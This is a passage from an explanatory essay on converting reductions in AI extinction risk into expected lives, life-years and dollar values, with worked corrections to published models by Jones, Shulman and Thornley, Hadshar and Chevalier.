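Future growth in the field also weakens the microdoom model. If the field will have 10,000 people by the time dangerous AI arrives, the extra worker is number 10,001 and averts 1.7 microdooms, unless early work is worth more than later work.

### Evidence from intermediate outcomes

NunoSempere notes that a randomized trial cannot measure a project's effect on existential risk, because nobody can create several worlds, run the project in half of them and count how many survive. Estimating the effect by comparing the world with and without the project also leads to double counting. If a law lowers the risk by one basis point and could not have passed without each of three organisations, each can claim the whole basis point. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total, but calculating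 them would require comparing even more hypothetical worlds. NunoSempere's rough substitute is to lower an estimate in proportion to the number of people needed for the project to succeed.

Researchers can measure intermediate outcomes, such as research papers, new laws or careers. For example, they could compare the applicants a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the fellowship. Suppose the comparison shows that the fellowship added five researchers to the field. If each researcher averts 16 microdooms, the fellowship averted 80, but the figure of 16 still comes from the logarithmic curve rather than from a measurement.

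This kind of evidence can rule out projects that achieve nothing, and it is most useful for comparing similar projects. If one fellowship adds five researchers and another adds three of equal quality for the same money, the first is better whether a full-size field would lower the risk by 20 percentage points or by 0.2. Defenders of microdooms add that disagreements about the number of future people don't affect these rankings, because that number multiplies every project's value equally.

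This no longer works when the projects address different dangers, because the assumed reductions don't cancel out. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* compares AI safety with foods that could feed people after a nuclear winter, such as mushrooms, which grow without sunlight. In a version of the model based partly on a survey of researchers, the 100 millionth dollar spent on such foods had about an 84% chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety spending. A supporter of ALLFED, a charity that works on these foods, acknowledged that outside analyses had rated the two as closer to equal.

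Karnofsky argued in 2011 that donors should adjust rough estimates strongly towards a sceptical starting point, because GiveWell kept finding unwarranted optimism when it looked at charities more closely. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, still draws on cost-effectiveness estimates for its recommendations, according to an employee in a discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025).

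## Converting a risk reduction into lives for a given population

In the logarithmic model of AI safety work, one more worker in a field of 1,100 averts 16 microdooms. Few people can picture what that number means, so writers often convert it into lives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, averting 16 microdooms equals 128,000 expected lives saved. Hazem's sceptical estimate of 0.02 microdooms equals 160 expected lives saved.

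### The formula

A risk reduction restated as a number of lives saved is a lives-equivalent. To get one, multiply three numbers:

expected lives = absolute reduction × population at risk × chance that the catastrophe kills everyone

The last factor is 1 if the reduction is already a reduction in extinction risk. The absolute reduction has to be the fall in total risk, which is smaller than the fall in AI risk if something else would have killed the same people anyway.

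"Expected" means an average over possible futures. In nearly all of them the extra worker does not affect whether humanity survives, but in 16 out of a million the worker saves everyone. The arithmetic does not settle the ethical question of whether that is worth as much as saving 128,000 people for certain.

The table applies the formula to extinction risk for the world and two countries. The national populations come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

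| Reduction in extinction risk | World (8 billion) | United States (344 million) | United Kingdom (69 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 3.4 million | 690,000 |
| One basis point | 800,000 | 34,400 | 6,900 |
| One in a million (a microdoom, if everyone dies) | 8,000 | 344 | 69 |
| One millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | 80 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

Other reductions scale in proportion, so 3 basis points correspond to 2.4 million lives worldwide. These figures use a world population of 8 billion. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which interpolates between UN projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026. Rounding down to 8 billion lowers every result by less than 4%, which hardly matters when estimates of the risk reduction differ by factors of a hundred or more.

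The formula also means that no project can save more expected lives than the starting risk multiplied by the population. With the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, that maximum is about 30 million lives. A claim that an AI project saves 80 million is therefore inconsistent with their estimate.

### Errors with percentages

Impossible figures most often come from reading a relative reduction as an absolute one. In a population of 8 billion, a policy that lowers extinction risk from 3% to 2.97%, a relative reduction of 1%, saves 2.4 million lives in expectation. Someone who reads the 1% as a percentage point gets 80 million, about 33 times the correct figure.

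A reader's comment under Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) shows how easily a relative reduction could be mistaken for an absolute one. The commenter supposed that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion of safety research "could reduce the size of this risk by 1%", then multiplied 0.1 by 1% and by 8 billion people to get 8 million lives at $125 each. That is correct for a relative reduction. But someone who saw only "reduce the risk by 1%" might multiply 1% by 8 billion and get $12.50 per life, which is ten times too low.

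Another error is to ignore the percent sign. A reduction of 0.01% is 0.0001 as a fraction, and multiplying it by 8 billion gives 800,000. Using 0.01 instead gives 80 million, a hundred times too many. This mistake is easier to make when the percentage is in scientific notation, because a number like 10⁻⁸ already looks like a complete probability.

Another comment under Lewis's estimate quotes an earlier calculation by the Oxford Prioritisation Project of how far £10,000 would have to lower existential risk to match a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. The answer was 4 × 10⁻⁸%. With the percent sign, this is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 3 lives out of 7.6 billion, at roughly £3,300 each. Without it, £10,000 would have to save 304 lives, at £33 each. Bed net charities need thousands of pounds to save a life, so the first reading must be right. Comparing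 a result with a known cost is a good way to catch a missing factor of a hundred.

### World and national populations

A national government may want to count only its own citizens. A project that lowers the risk of human extinction by one basis point saves 34,400 American lives in expectation. A US agency can fairly use that figure as long as it says that about 95% of the beneficiaries live elsewhere. Presenting 34,400 as the project's total effect would understate it by a factor of 23. If a British agency presented only the British lives saved as the total, the factor would be 116.

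The reverse error is to multiply a national risk reduction by the world's population. Suppose better protection for the power grid lowers by one basis point the chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the United States and no one elsewhere. This saves 34,400 expected lives, but multiplying by 8 billion gives 800,000. The mistake is easiest to make when a report covers both national and global dangers, such as a cyberattack on one country and a pandemic that spreads everywhere.

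### Catastrophes with survivors

Many estimates of AI risk include outcomes that leave people alive. The 25% median from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, for example, covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Multiplying it by 8 billion gives 2 billion expected deaths, but only if every case of disempowerment kills everyone. If extinction makes up two-fifths of the 25%, the figure is 800 million, and one microdoom corresponds to 3,200 lives instead of 8,000.

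Converting a project's risk reduction into lives requires an estimate of the share of people who would die in the catastrophes it prevents, which may differ a lot from the share for the risk as a whole. Work that makes it harder to build pathogens with AI mainly prevents deaths. Work against a permanent AI-backed dictatorship may prevent an equally terrible outcome in which few people die. If each averts ten microdooms, the first could be worth nearly 80,000 lives and the second almost none. A lives-equivalent leaves out most of what is bad about disempowerment, so a writer who cares about both deaths and disempowerment should report them separately.

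The formula also leaves out people who die in catastrophes short of extinction. The superforecasters put the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2.13%, made up of 0.38 percentage points for extinction and 1.75 points for catastrophes with survivors. In a population of 8 billion, that means about 30 million expected deaths from extinction and at least 14 million from the lesser catastrophes.

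Including these deaths means replacing the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone with the average share of people it kills. For example, a project might lower the superforecasters' risk of an AI catastrophe by one basis point without changing the mix of outcomes. About 18% of those catastrophes kill everyone, so preventing them saves 143,000 expected lives. If each of the others kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the total is 208,000.

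The superforecasters' figures suggest that counting catastrophes short of extinction would roughly double or triple the expected deaths. Their 1% risk of extinction from all causes amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Their other 8.05 points of catastrophe risk add 64 million if each event kills a tenth of humanity, or 161 million if it kills a quarter. A reader of Lewis's estimate thought that preventing smaller catastrophes might make work on existential risk ten times as valuable as it looks, but a tenfold increase would require large contributions from disasters that kill fewer than one person in ten, which the tournament's threshold excludes.

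### When the catastrophe happens

Multiplying the risk reduction by 8 billion assumes the catastrophe happens today. A catastrophe "by 2100" could happen at any time in the next 74 years. Some of its victims would be people not yet born, and many people alive now would have died of other causes before it came.

A risk reduction can be converted into lives using any of three populations: everyone alive today, everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, or the people alive today who would still be alive then. The United Nations projects world population to reach 9.8 billion in 2054, peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

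We can use births to estimate how many of today's people will still be alive at the start of 2054. The UN reports that mothers under 18 had 4.7 million babies in 2024, about 3.5% of all births, which implies a total of 134 million. At that rate, about 3.7 billion people will be born between the middle of 2026 and the start of 2054. Subtracting them from the 9.8 billion people expected to be alive then, with a small allowance for those who are born and die in between, leaves about 6.2 billion of the people alive now.

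By 2100, everyone alive today will be at least 73. *Extending WID Population Series* (Gomez-Carrera, Moshrif and colleagues, 2024) uses UN data to project that 24% of the world's population will be 65 or older by then, so at most about 2.4 billion people alive today will still be living. Everyone over 80 in 2100 is already alive, so their number sets a minimum. The Taipei Times (2020) reported a projection by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation of 866 million people over 80 and 2.37 billion over 65. If the 1.5 billion people between those ages are spread evenly, about 700 million of them will be 73 or older. That makes roughly 1.5 billion survivors, less than a fifth of the people alive now.

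The next table shows what these numbers mean for a reduction of one basis point in the risk of extinction:

| Date of the catastrophe | Everyone alive at that date | Expected lives | Today's people still alive | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 830,000 | 8.3 billion | 830,000 |
| 2037 | 9.0 billion | 900,000 | 7.6 billion | 760,000 |
| 2054 | 9.8 billion | 980,000 | 6.2 billion | 620,000 |
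| 2100 | 10.2 billion | 1,020,000 | 1.5 billion | 150,000 |

The choice of population changes the estimated number of lives saved by less than a fifth if the catastrophe is about ten years away, but by a factor of almost seven if it happens in 2100. People who expect dangerous AI within a decade can therefore ignore the choice, but it matters for anyone who thinks most of the risk lies in the second half of the century.

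The superforecasters belong to the latter group, since they estimate a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and 92% of that risk falls after 2050. If the risk after 2050 is spread evenly over those 50 years, an average of about 4 billion of today's people would still be alive at the time of extinction. The expected number of deaths is then about 38 million counting everyone alive at the time, but only 16 million counting people alive now. Multiplying 0.38% by today's population of 8 billion gives 30 million, which matches neither figure.

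A prediction of the death toll should count everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, while an estimate of what a project does for people alive now should count only those of them who would still be alive then. None of these populations includes the people who would never be born because humanity had died out, and counting them requires a different kind of model.

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for particular people. Lewis distinguished two versions of this person-affecting view. The first counts only people who exist now, so it gives little weight to an extinction a century away. The second also counts people who will exist in any case, which makes it wrong to plant a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that almost any action eventually changes who will be conceived, so a view that counts the bomb's victims would have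 to be based on how many people there will be instead of which particular people they are. If he is right, the second version supports using everyone alive at the date of extinction as the population.

Population forecasts add some error. In August 2026, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projected that the population would peak at only 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). With their figure, a basis point in the mid-2050s is worth 900,000 lives instead of 980,000. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about any project's effect on the risk.

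The date matters more for some individual countries. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.42 billion in 2024 to 639 million in 2100, and Nigeria's to rise from 230 million to 477 million. A one-basis-point reduction in risk therefore equals 142,000 lives in China today and 64,000 in 2100, while the figure for Nigeria rises from 23,000 to 48,000.

### From lives to life-years

People alive today will eventually die even if extinction is prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts current deaths at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Preventing extinction gives people alive today the years they would otherwise lose. Counting life-years instead of lives reflects this, because a 20-year-old then counts for more than a 90-year-old.

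In 2018, Lewis made a simple estimate of the life-years that would be lost if everyone died immediately. The world had 7.6 billion people and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, and Lewis gave the mean age as 38. That leaves an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

Lewis then assumed an extinction risk of 1% over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and a project that spends $1 billion each year to cut that year's risk by 1% of its value. This lowers the year's risk by one in a million, which saves 247,000 expected life-years. Lewis used ranges instead of single values, which gave an average reduction of about 1.3 in a million and saved around 330,000 expected life-years, or about 10,000 lives.

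The model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably not the best way to help people alive now, because the best global health programmes are cheaper, but that its cost compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. This matters because many people assume the case for preventing extinction rests entirely on future generations.

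The published mean of $9,200 per life-year probably overstates the cost of the work. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year, a third of that figure. The mean is higher probably because Lewis averaged the cost over many simulated cases, which inflates the result, as it did NunoSempere's mean cost per basis point. The lower figure is better for a donor who wants to know how many life-years to expect from $1 billion.

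The spending and the risk reduction have to cover the same period. Lewis's project spends $1 billion every year, or $100 billion over the century, to cut the century's risk from 1% to 0.99%. That reduction of one basis point is worth 24.7 million life-years, at about $4,000 each. One reader thought that Lewis had overstated the cost a hundredfold, because the reader took the $1 billion to be a single payment, which would make each life-year cost only about $40. The reader corrected the comment. A phrase like "a billion-dollar project" doesn't specify whether the money is spent once or every year.

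Another reader described a model that multiplied 9.8 billion people in 2050 by 25 quality-adjusted life-years each, to get 245 billion at stake. (A quality-adjusted life-year is a year in full health, and years in poor health count for less.) The model assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, at £50,000 a year each, would lower the risk by one percentage point. That would cost £5 billion and save 2.45 billion quality-adjusted life-years, at about £2 each. The reader later thought the price should be at least 10 to 100 times higher. This model and the earlier one differ by less than 1% on how much humanity would lose, but by a factor of more than a thousand on the price of preventing it. Almost all of the disagreement about price comes from guesses about what the spending achieves, so better demographic data would do little to settle it.

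#### How many years people have left

Lewis's 32.5 years is probably too low. The median age of the world's population is 31, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, so Lewis's mean of 38 looks high. Bostrom likewise subtracted a median age of just over 30 from a life expectancy of 73, and rounded the result to 40 years. For 8.3 billion people, that is 332 billion life-years, about a third more than Lewis's total.

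Subtracting age from life expectancy also underestimates how many years people have left. Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, but anyone who has reached 40 has already survived those years. The subtraction also gives a negative number of years to anyone older than the life expectancy. For two people aged 20 and 85 and a life expectancy of 73, it gives 53 and minus 12 years, an average of 20.5. If the older person has 6 years left, the average is 29.5, even without correcting the younger person's figure. Adding up everyone's remaining life expectancy at their current age would give a better estimate.

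Lewis expected the ageing of the world's population to reduce the number of life-years at stake in later catastrophes. A reader replied that longer lives would largely offset this. The reader may well be right. Pew expects the median age to rise from 31 to 42 by 2100, while the UN expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. At that pace, life expectancy would reach almost 84 by 2100. The gap between life expectancy and median age would then be about 42 years, the same as today. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Alternative indicators of age and population ageing* cites a 2005 Nature article in which Sanderson and Scherbov similarly say that average remaining lifetimes can increase as populations age.

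This argument applies only if one counts everyone alive at the date of the catastrophe. The 1.5 billion of today's people still alive in 2100 will be very old. If they have ten years left each, a basis point of risk then is an expected loss of 1.5 million life-years for them, compared with 33 million for a basis point today. Between the two dates, the loss falls by a factor of about 5.5 in lives and 22 in life-years. Lewis noted that the risk is plausibly lower now than it will be later in the century, which makes the work even less valuable for someone who counts only people alive now.

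Adjusting for quality of life matters less. Halving the life-years would require an average disability weight of 0.5 among survivors, which Lewis compared to the weights used for major depression or blindness.

#### Longer lives and the cost of waiting

A large extension of human life would change the totals far more than any of these corrections. Bostrom considered a future in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) leads to medicine that keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). If there is a 10% chance that the survivors of this century's dangers live that long, and they otherwise have 40 years left, their average remaining life is 176 years, more than four times the original 40. That increase depends almost entirely on a guess about future medicine.

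With such long lives at stake, counting life-years can even favour taking a large risk of extinction. Bostrom compared launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises the life expectancy of people alive now whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The comparison ignores everyone who is not yet alive, and it assumes that a launch without disaster would bring the medicine. It also treats a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for a normal lifespan, although Bostrom acknowledged that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

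Waiting for safer AI also loses lives in this framework, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom's models of when to launch use a death rate of 1 person in 40 each year, which follows from giving everyone an expected 40 years left and a constant risk of death. In a population of 8.3 billion, that would be more than 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The models therefore overstate the deaths during a one-year delay by a factor of more than three. The average number of years people have left is enough to calculate the loss from an immediate extinction, but the loss from a delay depends on when people would otherwise die.

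### A checklist for lives-equivalents

A complete statement can be short. For example: "This policy would lower the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 3% to 2.97%. With a population of 8 billion, that is 2.4 million expected lives." Whether writing such a claim or reading one, it helps to go through these steps:

1. Name the outcome, its cause and the end date.
2. Give the risk before and after, so that nobody has to guess whether the reduction is absolute or relative.
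3. Turn percentages into fractions before multiplying (0.01% is 0.0001).
4. Say whether the lives are the world's or one country's.
5. Say whether they belong to people alive today, everyone alive at the date of the catastrophe, or today's people still alive then.
6. If the outcome can leave survivors, give the average share of people it would kill.
7. Match the period of any cost to the period of the risk reduction.
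8. Check that the result is no larger than the starting risk multiplied by the population.
9. Give a range of lives as wide as the range for the risk reduction. An estimate of 0.02 to 50 microdooms means 160 to 400,000 lives if everyone would die.

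## Putting a money value on a risk reduction

A government choosing between preventing a catastrophe and building hospitals needs to compare their benefits, usually in money. Regulators already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and several researchers have applied that price to disasters that could kill everyone. By this method, even a slight cut in the risk from AI is worth billions of dollars. Whether a government should pay for it depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

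### How economists infer the value of a life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death in the group. Suppose 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. On average, one worker dies each year, and together they receive $10 million for taking the risk, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for that sum.

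Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, often 1 in 10,000. They can also look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much more employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

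### Jones's model of AI spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year.

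But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides income y between consumption and spending x on safety. At the end of a period, normally ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u is the benefit from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it for the delay. The best x is the point at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces. The risk falls with spending according to

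δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in a later presentation. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

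| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 |

Recommended spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective. If it hardly works, the money is better spent on something else, and if it works very well, a smaller budget is enough.

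Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

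#### A problem with the units

The baseline recommendation is inconsistent with the model's own inputs. Spending a year's output, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, each buy a reduction worth only about 40 cents. Yet the recommendation is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, on a reduction worth about $33,000 per person.

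The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equations measure spending in decades of GDP but the value of life in years of consumption, so each life counts for about ten times too much. Correcting this has the same effect on recommended spending as dividing the starting risk by ten. The figures in the table for risks of 0.5% and 2% then apply to risks of 5% and 20%, and a 1% risk justifies no spending. By a rough calculation, recommended spending would also be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations.

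With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The median AI author's estimate of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and the tournament AI experts' estimate of 3% would justify just under 3% of GDP. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify no spending. The size of the risk therefore matters much more than Jones's results suggest.

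#### What drives the result

The assumed effectiveness of spending matters even more. If spending a year's US GDP of $31 trillion reduces extinction risk by 25 basis points, each basis point costs about $1.2 trillion. Most of the donors' estimates of that cost were between tens of millions and tens of billions of dollars. At $10 million a life, a one-basis-point reduction is worth $344 billion to the people of the United States, which is far more than most of the donors' estimates but well below Jones's $1.2 trillion.

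Jones used a wide range of prices, rather than deriving one from evidence about safety research, because nobody knows the true value. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* shows how much the recommended spending depends on this value. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its value, as in one of Jones's rough calculations, the recommended amount is about $1,000 a person, compared with 16% of $86,000 (almost $14,000) in the baseline. Li Gan's later *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how to pace AI when the productivity of safety research is unknown.

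Models that leave out how effective the spending would be put a very high value on reducing risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculated that even if the probability of disaster is about 1%, society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. But they compared a risky future with one in which safety is certain, so their figure is the most that complete safety could be worth, not a budget for research that might fail.

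Jones considered a smaller budget of $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, straightforward to justify. If each basis point of risk reduction is worth $344 billion, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 29 in a million. A reduction of that size is plausible for the first $100 billion spent on a neglected problem, though nobody has shown that the money would achieve it.

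### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a specific set of measures would pass the kind of test that US agencies apply to road safety. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tournament's 10% of humanity. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculated the risk as follows:

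1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 17%.
2. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 1.03% chance of dying in one this decade.
4. Allowing for people who die of other causes first leaves about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

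Their package includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. The items add up to $320 billion over ten years, which they rounded up to $400 billion. They assumed the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

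Money saved in ten years is worth less than money today, so agencies discount future benefits. Shulman and Thornley used a high rate of 7% a year and assumed that the government pays at the start while the benefit comes at the end:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package therefore returns about $1.60 for every dollar spent. Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, a share worth $517 billion. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost if the risk reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley considered more realistic, each life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3%.

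The weakest input is again the effect of the spending. Shulman and Thornley defended the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. The package breaks even at 0.062 points, only about 40% below even their cautious assumption. That margin nearly disappears if the benefit is instead valued at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, which lowers it to $412 billion.

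The argument is stronger for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has no comparable record of disasters, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. If each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe is valued at $646 billion, that spending pays for itself by lowering the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

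### Hadshar's figures from the tournament

Shulman and Thornley's estimates of risk come largely from Ord, whose figures are high. Hadshar applied their method to the superforecasters' much lower forecasts in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post whose workings she said she had not checked. The main result is easy to reproduce:

1. A 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, multiplied by a projected population of about 10.3 billion, gives 39.3 million expected deaths worldwide. About 1.5 million of them are in the United States.
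2. A relative reduction of 1% saves 15,000 of those American lives.
3. At $7 million each, they are worth $105 billion.
4. Discounting at 3% a year over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 divides this by about 10, which leaves $10.5 billion.

The US government could justify spending billions of dollars on an absolute risk reduction of 38 in a million, which is far too small to detect.

Hadshar also valued a 1% cut in the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100, at only $5.9 billion. She assumed that each catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, which makes the figure too low as a total, because global catastrophes include extinction. She described it as a lower bound.

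#### How much discounting matters

US agencies use annual discount rates between 2% and 7%. Over ten years the choice makes a moderate difference, but over 78 years it can decide the result. The table shows what the same 15,000 lives are worth today:

| Annual discount rate | Deaths in 10 years | Deaths in 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| 2% | $86 billion | $22 billion |
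| 3% | $78 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 7% | $53 billion | $0.5 billion |

Hadshar chose 3% because many people consider 7% too high. She also placed every death at the end of the period, which makes the discount as large as possible. If the catastrophe came in 2075, the lives would be worth about $22 billion at 3%. Agencies discount partly because money can earn a return elsewhere, which applies to any public spending, and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. The second reason is harder to defend when the people who die in 2100 are not the ones who are impatient now.

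Extinction risk can be a reason to discount the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, assumed that each year humanity dies out with probability M and each surviving person dies with probability m. Selfish people should then discount future consumption at a rate of about M + m, since they may not live to enjoy it. For people who care about their descendants, having children can offset m but not M. Growiec and Prettner concluded that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

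This applies best to risks that a project can't remove. If humanity faces a background risk of 1% a year, it has a 46% chance of surviving the next 78 years, so a project that prevents a disaster in 2100 loses more than half its value. When the risk that the project does address is higher, there is normally more to gain, and optimal spending in Jones's model is higher.

### One person's death and everyone's

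The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, such as accidents at work. All three studies add up those individual values to get the cost of extinction. Judith Chevalier, replying to Jones in *Existential AI risk* (2025), agreed that society should invest much more but doubted that this sum reflects what people are willing to pay.

Chevalier tested this approach on asteroids. She estimated the annual risk of an asteroid destroying all or a large part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guessed that $3 billion of NASA's work had halved it. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,080 of 340 million Americans in expectation, at a cost of around $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she took as Jones's benchmark.

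A low price per life may mean that the protection was cheap, not that Americans value their lives less when everyone might die together. The second conclusion follows only if NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and Congress declined, which is why Chevalier assumed constant returns. Counting only ten years of benefits also makes each life look more expensive than it was, because she assumed that the risk reduction was permanent. She suggested that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and noted that 60% of adults in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority.

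Even at $0.75 million a life, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth about $26 billion to the United States. That is less than the $40 billion per basis point implied by Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, but far more than many of the donors' estimates.

Applying values from small risks to large ones is another problem. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last. The problem is also less serious for a project that lowers extinction risk by one basis point (1 in 10,000), since economists often ask about risks of that size.

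Shulman and Thornley argued that a death in a catastrophe is likely to be more unpleasant than a traffic death and so may deserve a higher value, as the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended for cancer deaths. Lashkari asked whether society should be especially cautious when it doesn't know the probabilities, and plan for the worst plausible case. Planning this way favours more spending if the size of the risk is uncertain, but less if it is unclear whether the spending works.

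### Whose lives, and who pays

The value of a statistical life rises with income. Chevalier reported that European estimates are about half the American ones, so the same reduction in risk is worth less per person in Europe. Hadshar calculated that the 1% relative reduction would be worth $274.5 billion worldwide if every life were valued at the American rate. She acknowledged that this is its worth to a hypothetical actor, since no government values foreign lives this way across all its policies.

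National estimates leave out most of the benefit, because a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone. This gives each government a reason to let others pay. Chevalier pointed out that the United States and Europe account for nearly all spending on asteroid defence, and expected the problem to be worse for AI because countries also profit from developing it. Shulman and Thornley saw an opportunity for countries to share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

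A project can also pass a government's test without being the best use of a donor's money. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, noted that charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of Jones's $10 million per life. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but thought Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the higher figure for their own citizens.

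### What the money would buy

Jones's model treats economic growth as given and safety as something to buy separately. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, objected that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development itself. Gans overstates his point, since researchers also work on alignment and control of AI systems, but a slowdown does have costs that a safety budget doesn't include.

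People could also die while waiting for safer AI, as in Bostrom's models. Jones had earlier estimated the one-time extinction risk that people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. For fairly risk-averse people, it was 2% or less, but it rose to about 25% if AI also halved death rates.

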